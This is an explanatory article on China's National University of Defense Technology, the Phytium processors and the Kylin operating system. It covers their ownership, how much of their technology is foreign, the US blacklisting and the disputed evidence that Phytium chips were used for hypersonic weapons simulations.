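# The National University of Defense Technology, Phytium Processors and the Kylin Operating System

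## The university, the chip company and the operating system

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China. It is based in Changsha, Hunan province, and answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The FeiTeng line of processors and the Kylin operating system both began at NUDT, and Chinese government offices now buy them in place of foreign products. The company Phytium designs and sells FeiTeng processors, and the company KylinSoft owns Kylin. China Electronics Corporation (CEC), a state-owned electronics group, backs both companies.

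In April 2021 the US Commerce Department put Phytium on its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to send it items covered by US export rules. People have since argued about how Chinese the technology is, whether Phytium's chips helped with research on hypersonic weapons, and what the blacklisting achieved.

A processor is the chip that performs a computer's calculations. Its instruction set is the list of basic commands it can carry out, and a program prepared for one instruction set must be converted to run on another. An operating system is the software that manages the computer and lets other programs use it. Windows and Linux are examples, and anyone may copy and modify Linux. Like many chip designers, Phytium designs processors but owns no factory. It pays a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, to produce them.

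### Why a military university builds computers

NUDT opened in Harbin in 1953 as the PLA's Military Academy of Engineering. More than 300 Soviet experts helped build it up before Sino-Soviet relations broke down in the 1960s. Most of the academy moved south to Changsha in 1970, when war with the Soviet Union looked possible, and it took its present name in 1978.

Armed forces want fast computers because much of what they need to know is expensive to learn by experiment. Engineers can test a missile's shape in a wind tunnel, but calculating the airflow around hundreds of variants costs far less. A supercomputer makes such calculations practical by using many processors on one problem. Civilian scientists use the same machines, which is one reason it is hard to classify a given supercomputer as military.

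NUDT finished its first supercomputer, Yinhe-1 (*Yinhe* means Galaxy), in 1983. It could do 100 million calculations a second. Its successors reached one billion in 1992 and 13 billion in 1996. The Tianhe series followed, named after another Chinese word for the Milky Way. Tianhe-1 entered the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, in fifth place in November 2009. A year later an upgraded version, Tianhe-1A, took first place with 2.57 quadrillion calculations a second, roughly 26 million times the speed of Yinhe-1. Tianhe-2 held the top position from 2013 to 2016.

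Machines like these need processors and an operating system, and a PLA university that buys both abroad can lose access if foreign governments block the sales. In 2015 the Commerce Department put NUDT on the Entity List for involvement in nuclear weapons activity, along with the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, a laboratory that NUDT runs. By then the university had spent more than a decade working on substitutes. A team under NUDT professor Xing Zuocheng had developed the FeiTeng processors for supercomputers, and both Tianhe-1 and Tianhe-2 ran a version of Kylin.

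### Phytium and its owners

*FeiTeng* means "to soar". Phytium's company brochure *飞腾的 2021* ("FeiTeng's 2021") traces the name to a line by the ancient poet Qu Yuan, who orders a phoenix to fly on by day and by night. According to the brochure, FeiTeng technology had been in development for more than 20 years since the first processor. Phytium itself was then seven years old, and the earlier development was done by NUDT, which the brochure does not name.

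Phytium was founded in August 2014, but two accounts of its founders differ. In China's business registration records, it is a joint venture of CEC, the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin and the Tianjin municipal government. Phytium itself names its founders as CEC, the government of Binhai New Area and the Tianjin Advanced Technology Research Institute.

Both lists include CEC and a local government, Tianjin's in one and that of its Binhai New Area district in the other. They differ mainly in the research partner. The registration records list the supercomputing centre, which NUDT runs, so by their account an arm of the military university was among the founders. The United States blacklisted the centre the following year. Phytium instead names a research institute without explaining who is behind it, and the institute's name alone does not establish a tie to NUDT. Both lists may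 be accurate, because Phytium writes only that the three bodies "jointly supported" its establishment, which does not necessarily mean they held shares. The legal register is better evidence of who first owned the company than a marketing brochure.

In 2021, Eric Lee of the Project 2049 Institute, an American think tank, described Phytium's executives as mostly former officers from NUDT.

Phytium's ownership has changed since its founding. Liao (2021), in *China Greatwall Tech Plunges as Supercomputer Unit Is Added to US Blacklist*, reported that China Greatwall Technology, a Shenzhen-listed computer maker in the CEC group, held 35 percent in April 2021. That is a large stake but not a majority, so the word "unit" in the headline slightly overstates the relationship. The figure dates from the week of the US blacklisting and may not match the present stake.

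In the same month the company dropped "Tianjin" from its registered name, a change it connects with its expansion across the country. Its headquarters stayed in Tianjin, but it had opened subsidiaries in other cities, including Changsha, where the university is based. Xi Jinping had already praised the company's work on a visit to Tianjin in January 2019.

### From a research project to KylinSoft

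Kylin is named after the *qilin*, a beast of Chinese myth. NUDT began work on it in 2001 under the 863 Program, a state research programme, to make China less dependent on foreign operating systems. The developers wanted a secure, high-performance server system that could run programs written for Linux. They first intended it for the military and other parts of the government. Early versions drew on FreeBSD, a free operating system from the United States, and Kylin moved to Linux with version 3.0.

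Kylin's move into the wider market began in December 2010, when NUDT signed a partnership with China Standard Software, a company that already sold a desktop version of Linux. The two launched a joint brand, NeoKylin, for government offices, defence, energy and other sectors. By 2014 the northeastern city of Siping had moved its computers from Windows to NeoKylin. In September 2015 the American manufacturer Dell reported that 42 percent of the personal computers it sold in China were running the system. That figure counts computers at the point of sale, and buyers could easily replace the operating system afterwards.

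For some years, China Standard Software sold NeoKylin while Tianjin Kylin sold the line descended from the university's own work. The two companies merged in 2020 to form KylinSoft. Its parent is China Software, a Shanghai-listed company that CEC controls. China Software's sustainability report for 2025 (中国软件, 2026) lists the "reorganisation" of Kylin among the milestones of 2020. The university no longer appears as a named parent in the chain of ownership.

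The same report gives the Kylin system more than 35 years of history, which would date it to about 1990, but NUDT's project started in 2001. The company must be counting older operating-system work by other predecessors, much as Phytium counts years from before its founding.

CEC's side has put a lot of money into the business. According to an August 2026 filing by 中国软件 (2026), the parent sold 90 million new shares in June 2025, raised 2.0 billion yuan and passed the proceeds to KylinSoft. The sustainability report gives 3 billion yuan as the year's fundraising, without a breakdown; accountants verified the 2.0 billion. By the end of June 2026, KylinSoft had used 373 million yuan of the proceeds and held 1.2 billion in deposits and similar products.

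### Where Kylin stands now

The current version is V11, which KylinSoft released in 2025. 中国软件 describes it as the first commercial system in China built on version 6.6 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The company says Kylin had passed 17 million installations at more than 210,000 customers by the end of 2025. That is about 80 installations per customer, which suggests the product is for institutions rather than households.

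The server edition of V11 has since received an update, SP1. On 20 September 2026, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center announced that SP1 had passed a state assessment at Level II. Assessors look at a supplier's technical independence, security, supply chain and long-term support, and buyers in government, finance, energy and transport use the results when choosing systems. The portal China.com (中华网) reported the result in an article that reads like a company announcement, *银河麒麟高级服务器操作系统V11 SP1通过安全可靠测评II级评定* (2026).

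That article also repeats a statistic the company often cites, that KylinSoft has led China's Linux market for 15 years in a row, according to the research firm CCID Consulting. That ranking excludes Windows. The article also ranks KylinSoft first in servers and in desktops, but only among Chinese suppliers. It is safe to conclude that KylinSoft is the leading Chinese seller of Linux systems, especially to the state, but the rankings don't show its share of all computers in China.

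KylinSoft earned a net profit of 154 million yuan in the first half of 2026, according to *中国软件减亏显著 麒麟OS市占率15连冠催生第二增长曲线* (2026), a report on the half-year figures by the finance portal 中财网. China Software as a whole lost 12.4 million yuan over the same period, and its revenue fell by a fifth.

### Four systems called Kylin

The names cause a lot of confusion, partly because people say "Kylin" for all of them.

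Galaxy Kylin is the line that descends from NUDT's project, and KylinSoft sells it as V11. Its Chinese name, *Yinhe Qilin*, shares its first word with the names of the university's supercomputers of the 1980s and 1990s. When a Chinese ministry or bank announces that it has installed Kylin, it usually means this product.

NeoKylin is the brand that came from the 2010 partnership with China Standard Software. For a time it was the better known of the two on ordinary office computers, and reports from the mid-2010s about China's replacement for Windows are mostly about NeoKylin. Its maker is now part of KylinSoft.

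Ubuntu Kylin, by contrast, began as a Chinese edition of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux from the British company Canonical. Canonical agreed with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in 2013 to produce it, and NUDT took part in the development. The first release came out in April 2013. The system is free and made for desktops and laptops, and its latest version dates from October 2026. The project's *About UKylin* page gives a total of more than 32 million downloads. This figure isn't comparable to Galaxy Kylin's 17 million installations, because one person can download the system many times and never install it.

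openKylin, the youngest, appeared in the summer of 2022. It is an open-source version of Kylin, meaning that anyone may read and change the code, and a community of developers maintains it. China Software counts it among its own research achievements, and in 2025 it won a top prize from the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional body for computing.

### Why CEC sells the chip and the system together

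CEC markets Phytium processors and the Kylin operating system together as the "PK system". The product ranges fit each other well. Phytium makes separate processor series for servers, desktop computers and embedded use in equipment such as power-station controls. KylinSoft has versions of Kylin for servers, desktop computers, and industrial and connected devices.

Part of the reason for selling the chip and the operating system together is technical. A new processor is of little use to an office until somebody has adapted an operating system to its instruction set and written the firmware that starts the machine and the drivers for the screen, disk and network. The programs people work with must then be adapted too. In July 2021, Phytium set up a joint laboratory with software companies for the lower layers of this work. By the end of that year, by its own count, software makers had adapted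 6,672 products to its processors, more than 60 percent of them new that year. An office that moves from a Windows computer to a Phytium one cannot simply carry its old programs across, so it will want a supplier that has already tested the chip and the operating system together and takes responsibility for the result.

Government policy also favours the pairing. Under a programme known as *xinchuang*, roughly "innovation in information technology applications", Chinese authorities are replacing foreign hardware and software in offices and important industries. Buying Phytium processors with Kylin replaces both the chip and the operating system in one purchase, whereas running Windows on a Chinese processor or Kylin on an Intel chip would replace only one of them. An early case was a China Mobile customer service hall in Wenzhou, which installed computers with Phytium's D2000 desktop processor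 in October 2021. Phytium calls it the first demonstration hall in China's telecoms industry to use the PK system.

CEC also has its own interest in the sale, because it has a stake in both sellers and gains from each half. That motive is a reasonable inference from the ownership.

Customers can still use Kylin and Phytium processors separately. Kylin runs on processors that use Intel and AMD's instruction set, as well as on those that use Arm, the British-designed instruction set of Phytium's current chips. At the end of 2021, Phytium counted 70 operating-system products from 25 suppliers that worked with its processors.

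## How much of Kylin and Phytium is Chinese

CEC sells the PK system as a Chinese replacement for foreign computers. The makers and their critics often use "Chinese" in different senses. The makers mean that Chinese companies control the technology, while the critics ask who created it.

### The makers' case

On state television in June 2021, Dan Jianqun, a lead scientist on CEC's Kylin project, argued for control. The South China Morning Post's *From Mars to the moon* quotes him comparing using other people's systems to building a house on their land, where somebody can destroy it overnight. On this view, control depends on having the source code, the text that programmers write and can read. A customer who buys Windows gets a finished program and relies on Microsoft to repair it. KylinSoft's engineers have Kylin's source code, so they can look for flaws, change how the system works and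 keep maintaining it if a foreign partner pulls out.

Having the code also helps against back doors, hidden ways into a system that a supplier or an intelligence agency might leave. In *银河麒麟V10*, a *Hunan Daily* feature by Wang (2022), KylinSoft staff say they examine the outside code they bring in, add newly discovered attack methods to a tool that automatically attacks their own system, and repair whatever fails. OSW's *Open code, closed system* (2025), a commentary from a Polish think tank, makes the general point that back doors are easier to find when anyone can read the code.

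Phytium presents itself as a leading Chinese supplier of independently developed processors, and some of its best examples come from power stations. In August 2021 the state power company Huaneng started a monitoring system running on Phytium's FT-2000/4 processor at its Xiaowan hydroelectric station. Phytium calls it the first fully domestic system for a 700-megawatt generating unit. A station operator has good reason to prefer a supplier in Tianjin, because a foreign government could order a foreign supplier to stop shipping.

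### The sceptics' case

Sceptics reply that Kylin and Phytium's chips are built on foreign technology. Kylin's developers took their kernel first from FreeBSD and then from Linux. Phytium's current chips use Arm's instruction set. Phytium's engineers relied on American software to design them, and a Taiwanese factory made the advanced ones. Techzine's *"First Chinese OS" isn't as Chinese as it seems* raises the same doubt about openKylin 1.0, which runs on Linux kernel 6.1.

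This argument holds even if only some parts are foreign, because a chip company that loses its design tools or its factory can't produce its next processor, however much of the rest it owns.

### Kylin and FreeBSD

The Kylin team acknowledged early on that it had used FreeBSD. In February 2006 it answered doubters on its web forum with a statement on the system's origins, the National University of Defense Technology's *关于银河麒麟操作系统的说明* (2006). The statement described a kernel with two layers. The lower layer handled basics such as memory and scheduling, and followed Mach, a kernel from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. The team had built the upper layer, which provided services such as the file system, on FreeBSD 5.0 while that version was still in development. It had also written a compatibility layer so that programs compiled for Linux would run unchanged. Most of the software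 outside the kernel came straight from Linux.

The Kylin team had considered using Linux for the kernel too, but gave three reasons for deciding against it: Linux's licence, the GPL, restricted what they could do with the code; they had no leading role in Linux development; and the military insisted that Kylin's security features stay out of open source. To avoid GPL code, the team even chose a slower file system from the FreeBSD family over a faster one from Linux.

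On 27 April 2006 an anonymous Chinese student in Australia, writing as "Dancefire", published an analysis that found Kylin's kernel 99.45 percent similar to that of FreeBSD 5.3. The figure covers only the kernels, not the desktop and other programs around them, and it doesn't measure how important the remaining 0.55 percent was. A reader of Security.NL's *China's superveilig OS is FreeBSD kloon* (2009), a Dutch news report that revived the figure, suggested that the difference might consist of home-made security fixes.

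The developers' February statement predates the 99.45 percent figure, but it contains their main defences. They wrote that Kylin looked like FreeBSD from outside because the service layer produced most of the messages users saw. They also warned that the public download was a cut-down edition without features meant for sensitive customers. Outsiders could therefore test only that edition, and the military one may have differed more from FreeBSD.

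Even so, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the team's description of its design. If the public edition contained a substantial lower layer of separate origin, the match should have been well below 99 percent. The team also said it had started from FreeBSD 5.0, but the near-perfect match was with 5.3, so the team probably kept importing newer FreeBSD code.

Later evidence also indicates that Kylin was based on FreeBSD. One of its developers confirmed this at the EuroBSDCon conference in 2006. Andrew Pantyukhin's account of the talk described a FreeBSD kernel with Linux programs around it and a lot of glue code. His account is preserved in a reply by Foo (2007), in *chinese use of FreeBSD?*. China's science ministry announced the finished system in December 2006, and a news summary reposted by m.aleks (2006) also gives FreeBSD as its basis. Bueno (2009), in *Cyber Warfare and Kylin thoughts*,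 identified the kernel of the downloadable Kylin 2.1.1a as FreeBSD with Linux compatibility.

The National University of Defense Technology team published test results to support its claims about Kylin. With 1,000 simultaneous connections, Kylin handled 2,285 web operations a second, against 773 for FreeBSD 5.3 and 750 for Red Hat 9.0, a version of Linux. The team had added its own web server, Keta, inside the kernel. On an Oracle database test, Kylin beat FreeBSD but lost to Red Hat. The team also admitted that Kylin still lagged both systems in reading and writing data. A military test centre and a civilian one ran the comparisons, but the team chose which results to print. The web result is good evidence of useful engineering on top of FreeBSD, but a small amount of new code can make a large difference, so the kernel could still be nearly all FreeBSD.

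### Lawful copying and the claim of originality

FreeBSD's licence lets anyone copy the code, change it, sell the result and keep the changes secret. Apple combined Mach and FreeBSD code in the core of its Mac system, and the Kylin team cited this as a precedent. The licence's main condition is that copyright notices stay in place. Posters in a FreeBSD forum thread, *China's Kylin OS*, accused NUDT of breaking it. One quoted a Kylin licence that assigned copyright in the kernel to the university and banned redistribution of the source, and another complained that somebody had altered the original notices in the files. Altering the notices would be a breach, but the accusation comes from anonymous posters, who also noted that the code had disappeared from the website.

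Being allowed to use FreeBSD's code did not make Kylin's developers its authors. Kong Jinzhu, a senior KylinSoft executive who joined the original team, told Wang that no operating system developed by Chinese people existed when the project started in 2002, and presented Kylin as the answer. Kylin falls well short of that standard because its kernel matches FreeBSD's almost completely. It does much better on control, since the team had the code and could change it without asking anyone.

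Some Americans also overestimated Kylin's novelty. In April 2009 the consultant Kevin Coleman told a US congressional commission that Kylin had "hardened" Chinese servers and made American cyberweapons ineffective against them. Schneier (2009) guessed in *Kylin* that this was hype from agencies looking for money. Coleman's claim is hard to reconcile with the FreeBSD evidence, because foreign specialists already knew most of that kernel's code.

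### Linux, and the work with Canonical

In Kylin 3.0 the developers adopted the Linux kernel, which they had earlier rejected. This gave them much more compatible software and a worldwide group of programmers who find and fix faults. It also bound them to the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified Linux kernel to give recipients its source code on the same terms.

Kylin still depends on outside work. KylinSoft's V11 uses Linux 6.6, although TechNode's *China releases Linux-based KylinOS V11 to strengthen the nation's OS ecosystem* (2025) presents it as a step in Chinese self-reliance. The community edition, openKylin, adopts new software faster. In *Kernel Leap, Intelligence Native*, the project announced a move to Linux 7.0 and the latest international versions of its compilers and basic libraries. For an earlier update, it merged more than 10,000 patches and kernel improvements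 from upstream, the projects that supply its code.

Such borrowing is normal. OSW cites a Linux Foundation estimate that open code makes up 70 to 90 percent of the typical software product. Relying on open code exposes Kylin to politics, though less than a commercial contract would. After the invasion of Ukraine, the Linux project removed Russian developers, and Chinese ones could face the same treatment. KylinSoft would keep the code it already has, but its engineers would lose influence over new versions and have to maintain more of their changes alone.

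Ubuntu Kylin is the clearest case of open foreign participation. Canonical's *Ubuntu Kylin booms in China with over 1,300,000 downloads* (Melamut, 2014) credits Ubuntu Kylin's Chinese features to joint development with NUDT and CSIP, a Chinese government software agency. In Canonical's *NUDT talks Ubuntu Kylin and its 14.10 release* (2014), NUDT's Jonas Zhang said that more than 50 people from the three organisations worked on the system, and that most of the full-time engineers came from NUDT. According to Zhang, a NUDT employee had overall responsibility and a Canonical employee managed the project. The team started from Ubuntu, added Chinese language support and applications, and sent improvements back to the original projects.

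NUDT also published new work of its own under the GPL, a licence the Kylin team had made an effort to avoid in 2006. One example is a program file that carries the university's copyright (National University of Defense Technology, 2013). An article that Ubuntu Kylin (2014) republished from the *People's Daily* website gives a reason for publishing code this way, which is that Chinese developers must contribute more code before they can have more say in open source. This is a sensible answer to the team's old complaint that it had no leading role in Linux.

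### Kylin on the way to the Moon and Mars

Chinese spacecraft engineers used Kylin in the Chang'e-5 Moon mission and in Tianwen-1, which landed on Mars in May 2021. The KylinSoft engineer Liu Jun told Wang that Liu's team changed 120,000 lines of code and solved more than 180 problems to meet Tianwen-1's requirements. The team cut the system's response time for urgent tasks from 20–30 milliseconds to 8.

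Liu told state television that Kylin began as a system for computers on the ground and needed faster processing to go into space, according to the South China Morning Post. Wang's article focuses on the ground side, where software running on Kylin sends commands to the spacecraft. Yu (2025) reports that the company's overall record in national space projects is more than 100,000 hours of operation without a fault, but this figure doesn't show how many computers ran Kylin or which tasks they did.

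The missions are strong evidence that Chinese engineers control the code, because they would have struggled to make these changes if they couldn't read and alter it. They are weaker evidence that Chinese engineers wrote it, since 120,000 changed lines are less than half a percent of the Linux kernel, which had more than 27 million lines by 2020. CEC maintains that Chinese military researchers wrote Kylin's main code, with elements from FreeBSD and Linux. That may be true of particular security functions, but not of the kernel, because the system is built on Linux.

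### Phytium's first chips: SPARC

A processor's cores are the units that carry out instructions, and a chip with eight cores can work on eight jobs at once. Chipmakers label their manufacturing processes in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number generally means a newer process that fits more circuits into the same space.

NUDT's FeiTeng-1000 ran at 0.8 to 1 gigahertz (GHz) and used SPARC, an instruction set from the American company Sun Microsystems. Sun had also published the full design of its UltraSPARC T2 processor under the name OpenSPARC. Both chips had eight cores, handled 64 instruction streams at once and were made with a 65 nm process. These similarities don't prove copying, but specialists reporting to a European supercomputing partnership wrote in 2012 that FeiTeng drew on OpenSPARC. NUDT's engineers still had work to do, including links between processors and connections to newer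 memory.

The Tianhe-1A supercomputer contained 2,048 FeiTeng chips. They ran its service nodes, the computers through which people use and manage the machine. Its 14,336 Intel processors and 7,168 Nvidia graphics chips did most of the calculating. Each Nvidia chip could do about 515 billion calculations a second and each Intel chip about 70 billion. Across all the Intel and Nvidia chips, that adds up to 4.70 quadrillion, which is the machine's entire official theoretical peak, so the FeiTeng chips added nothing to that figure.

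The FT-1500 doubled the number of cores to 16 and reached 1.8 GHz on a 40 nm process. It was still based on OpenSPARC, but its designers added wide vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at a time. Tianhe-2 had 4,096 FT-1500s, with a combined peak of at most 0.59 quadrillion calculations a second. The machine's official peak of 54.9 quadrillion includes only its Intel chips, and adding the FT-1500s would have raised it by about 1 percent.

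### The change to Arm

Phytium's next chip, the FT-1500A, switched to the Arm instruction set. Phytium has stayed with Arm ever since.

| Processor | Cores | Core design | Process | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-1500A | 4 or 16 | FTC660 | 28 nm | by 2015 |
| FT-2000/64 | 64 | FTC661 | 28 nm | 2017 |
| FT-2000+/64 | 64 | FTC662 | 16 nm | 2019 |
| FT-2000/4 | 4 | FTC663 | 16 nm | 2019 |
| S2500 | 64 | FTC663 | 16 nm | 2020 |
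| D2000 | 8 | FTC663 | 14 nm | 2020 |

Published lists often date the older chips later than other evidence suggests. They put the FeiTeng-1000 in 2011, but Tianhe-1A was already using it in November 2010. They put the FT-1500 in 2014, but a visitor to NUDT described it as part of Tianhe-2 in June 2013. The usual date for the FT-1500A is 2016, but Linux developers received code to support it in February 2015.

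For the newest chips, the same lists probably err in the opposite direction. They date the S5000 server line and the D3000 desktop line to 2021, a year after Phytium announced the S2500 and a roadmap. But in its own review of 2021, Phytium reports projects that used the S2500, the D2000 and older processors. The processes listed for the S5000 (7 nm) and a 128-core S6000 (5 nm) are best read as plans. openKylin later added support for the D3000, so that chip did reach users.

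Arm sells two kinds of licence. A customer can license a core that Arm has already designed and build a chip around it. Or it can license only the instruction set, the rules that programs rely on, and design its own core. Its engineers must then work out the circuits that fetch instructions, predict which will come next and execute them. Two Arm processors can therefore run the same program with quite different circuits.

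Phytium's FTC cores belong to the second kind. Phytium numbers them in its own series instead of using an Arm name such as Cortex, and most generations of its chips have a new core design. This suggests that Phytium develops its own cores, though product names are weaker evidence than a published design would be. Arm's influence extends beyond the core. For example, the FT-1500A's interrupt controller, which signals the cores when a device needs attention, follows an Arm specification.

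The change to Arm therefore made Phytium's processors more original but also more dependent on a foreign company. NUDT's engineers had borrowed OpenSPARC, a finished American design whose licence let them keep using it. Phytium's engineers now do more of the design themselves, but they need Arm's permission to use the instruction set and any later version of it. OSW points to RISC-V, an open instruction set, as a way around such restrictions. openKylin already runs on RISC-V, but Phytium's main processors still use Arm.

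### Design software and the factory

A chip can have billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so engineers describe what it should do in code. Design software turns that code into circuits, places them on the chip, checks the timing and prepares the files for the factory. The two largest suppliers of this software, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. When Phytium designed its 16 nm chips, Chinese suppliers covered only part of this process, so Phytium could not realistically have used only Chinese tools. A company can own its entire design and still be unable to finish its next chip without a licence for the tools.

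Phytium does not mention Arm, its design software or its foundry in its review of 2021. TSMC made Phytium's advanced processors until that year. The Xiaowan monitoring system thus depended on a processor with a British instruction set, made with a 16 nm process from outside mainland China. "Fully domestic" reasonably describes who designed and sold the system, but does not accurately describe everything that went into the processor.

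| Layer | What is Chinese | What is foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Early Kylin kernel | Security functions, Linux compatibility layer, Keta web server | FreeBSD code, Mach design |
| Current Kylin kernel | Security changes, real-time changes, support for Chinese chips | Linux |
| Rest of Kylin | Desktop, Chinese applications, testing | Most compilers and basic libraries |
| Ubuntu Kylin | Language support and applications, most full-time engineers | Ubuntu, Canonical's staff |
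| FeiTeng-1000 and FT-1500 | Chip links, vector units | SPARC, OpenSPARC design |
| FT-1500A and later | FTC cores, overall chip design | Arm instruction set |
| Chip design tools | Some individual programs | Main American tools |
| Manufacture of advanced chips until 2021 | None | TSMC |

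## Whether Phytium's chips served hypersonic weapons research

Phytium's reliance on American software and a Taiwanese factory became a political issue in April 2021. *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology* (Nakashima and Shih, 2021), published in the Washington Post on 7 April, reported that a supercomputer at a Chinese military research centre was using Phytium's chips to simulate hypersonic missiles. The US Commerce Department blacklisted the company the next day.

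The centre does work on hypersonic weapons, and its scientists have published calculations that they ran on Phytium chips. The evidence that they used those chips for hypersonic weapons is much weaker. It consists of statements by former US officials and Western analysts, many of whom the newspaper did not name.

### Why hypersonic design needs supercomputers

A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound, or about a mile a second. Mark Lewis, who had recently directed defence research at the Pentagon, told Nakashima and Shih that a conventional cruise missile would take an hour or two to reach a target in the Pacific, while a hypersonic one would take only minutes.

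Designing such a missile is hard because heat, lift and drag all depend on its shape. A sharper nose reduces drag but gets hotter. Iain Boyd of the University of Colorado Boulder said designers have to analyse hundreds to thousands of combinations, and that without supercomputers the work could take a decade.

To simulate a flight, engineers divide the space around the vehicle into a grid of small cells. A program calculates the pressure, speed and temperature of the air in each cell, then repeats the calculation for the next instant. Smaller cells capture more detail but require more calculation. The program therefore splits the grid among many processors, which have to keep exchanging results along the borders between their parts.

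### The research centre in Mianyang

The supercomputer belongs to the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC) in Mianyang, a city in Sichuan and a centre of nuclear weapons research. CARDC says it has 18 wind tunnels. Its director in 2021, Fan Zhaolin, was a PLA major general, but the centre's website showed Fan in civilian clothes.

The Commerce Department put CARDC on the Entity List in 1999 for contributing to the spread of missiles, and tightened the restrictions in 2016. Tai Ming Cheung, who directed an institute on global conflict at the University of California, San Diego, called the centre "a beating heart" of Chinese hypersonic research. Former US officials and researchers in the United States and Australia also said CARDC was heavily involved in hypersonic weapons. Neither the centre nor Fan replied to the newspaper.

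This part of the report is well supported. Cheung spoke on the record, and the US government had treated CARDC as a missile laboratory for more than two decades, beginning long before Phytium existed.

### The chips in CARDC's computers

In May 2016 CARDC unveiled a "petascale" supercomputer. Nakashima and Shih define petascale as one trillion calculations a second, but it is a thousand trillion. They correctly define "exascale", the next class up, as a million trillion.

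They also found papers from 2018 and 2019 in which CARDC scientists credited their calculations to Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series chips. CARDC probably added the 2000 series chips later, by upgrading its 2016 computer or building another one. Phytium announced the FT-2000/64 in August 2016, three months after CARDC unveiled that computer, according to *Chinese Chipmaker Unveils Speedy 64-Core ARM Processor* (Feldman, 2016). CARDC would have needed about 1,950 of these chips to reach petascale at the announced speed of 512 billion calculations a second each.

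One of the CARDC papers is by Chang, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Parallel Implicit Hole-cutting Method for Unstructured Chimera Grid*, who presented it at a conference in Barcelona. They ran a test on a cluster of "FT1500" processors at 1.5 GHz. The name is ambiguous, because NUDT's older SPARC chip was also called FT-1500 and Phytium's Arm chip is the FT-1500A. The clock speed points to Phytium. NUDT's chip ran at up to 1.8 GHz, whereas *phytium FT1500* (2017), a user's benchmark record, lists the FT-1500A at 1.5 GHz and shortens its name in the same way. (That user's computer also ran Kylin.)

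When several bodies move relative to one another, as when a rotor turns beside a fuselage, engineers can give each body its own grid and let the grids overlap. The program must then choose which grid's cells to use in each place and discard the rest, a step known as hole-cutting. Chang and colleagues tested their method on a harmless example, five spheres surrounded by 35.4 million cells. The job took 150 seconds with 28 processors and 13.05 seconds with 896. Doubling the number again to 1,792 saved only another 0.15 seconds, partly because the processors spent more time gathering data from each other. "Processors" here probably means cores, in which case 1,792 of them would fill 112 of the 16-core chips. The timings cover only the preparation of the grid, not the calculation of airflow.

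The same four scientists and one more colleague presented another paper in Barcelona that is much closer to weapons work. In *Design of dynamic inversion control law based on numerical virtual flight*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) used the hole-cutting method to simulate a highly manoeuvrable missile. They combined the airflow calculation with a model of the missile's motion and of the control system that turns its tail rudders. The missile had to raise its nose 30 degrees above its direction of flight and hold it there. In the best of six versions, it settled in 0.77 seconds after overshooting the target angle by 2.6 percent.

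CARDC scientists developed missile-simulation methods and tested part of one on Phytium chips. But the missile that Ma and colleagues simulated flew at Mach 0.6, and hypersonic flight begins at Mach 5. Their paper does not name the processor they used. They write that limited computing resources restricted them to two seconds of simulated flight, so they evidently did not have unrestricted use of a very large computer.

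CARDC's computing had grown considerably by 2020. In *Implementation of hybrid MPI+OpenMP parallelization on unstructured CFD solver*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the release of a store (a bomb, missile or fuel tank carried under an aircraft's wing). They ran their largest grid, which had 2.88 billion cells, on about 49,000 cores of an "in-house cluster". With 12 times as many cores as in their baseline run, the program ran about 6.6 times as fast. The abstract does not identify the cluster's processors, so it doesn't show how many Phytium chips CARDC had.

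### From the computer to the weapon

Nakashima and Shih acknowledge that the CARDC papers they found do not discuss hypersonic weapons. They rely on the former officials and analysts for the claim that the computer simulated such weapons.

There is a good case for believing them. CARDC is central to Chinese hypersonic research, and it built a large computer for aerodynamics. It would be strange if its scientists had not used that computer for one of their main subjects. The lack of hypersonic weapons in public papers is weak evidence against this, since a military laboratory has good reason to keep such work secret. Militaries also normally use supercomputers this way. Ma and colleagues cite, among earlier work in their field, the US Defense Department's CREATE programme, which develops simulation software for fixed-wing aircraft and helicopters.

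This evidence is incomplete, however, because CARDC had computers other than its in-house cluster and could have run a particular hypersonic simulation on one of them. Wang and colleagues ran their store simulation on both the cluster and Tianhe-2, which did most of its calculating with Intel chips. They also tested their software on the Common Research Model, a standard airliner shape, so the cluster was not reserved for weapons.

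How the unnamed sources knew also matters. An account from a former official who had seen intelligence on CARDC's computing jobs would be strong evidence, but an analyst who reasoned that a hypersonic laboratory must use its supercomputer for hypersonics would only be repeating the argument above. The published report does not separate the former officials' accounts from the analysts', and its opening attributes the simulation to both groups.

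CARDC probably ran some hypersonic simulations on Phytium chips. The public evidence does not show which weapon they were for or how much time they saved. China paraded the DF-17, a missile with a hypersonic glide vehicle, in October 2019, but Nakashima and Shih do not tie its design to this computer.

### How close Phytium was to the work

Nakashima and Shih describe a "partnership" between Phytium and CARDC. That would mean more than CARDC using Phytium's chips, since a laboratory can use a general-purpose chip without any help from the company that designed it. Their best support for a partnership is Tianhe-3, an exascale supercomputer that Phytium, CARDC, NUDT and the Tianjin supercomputing centre were developing together.

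Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputer Prototype Tested with AI Workloads* confirms the hardware part of that claim. It describes a Tianhe-3 prototype that used Phytium's 2000+ processors alongside another processor, the Matrix 2000+. It doesn't confirm that CARDC took part in the project, or that anyone intended the machine for missiles.

Eric Lee's description of Phytium's executives as mostly former NUDT officers also makes close contact with CARDC plausible. NUDT and CARDC work together on the relevant software. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), a joint team from the two institutions, wrote about running airflow programs on processors and graphics chips with many cores. Former officers would know whom to call at CARDC and would probably know what it does. But an executive's career is weak evidence about a particular sale. Nakashima and Shih relied on more directly relevant evidence,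 government records, to conclude that Phytium's main clients were the Chinese state and military.

### The replies

Phytium did not respond to the newspaper's repeated requests for comment. In *About Us*, Phytium accurately describes its products as general-purpose and AI processors for a broad range of devices, but does not say who buys them.

The most specific denial came from Alchip, a Taiwanese firm that handled the last stage of Phytium's chip design and dealt with TSMC on its behalf. Alchip's chief financial officer, Daniel Wang, said Phytium had signed an agreement that its chips were not for military use. He said Phytium had also told Alchip that its clients were civilians and that it made the 1500 and 2000 series specifically for commercial servers and personal computers.

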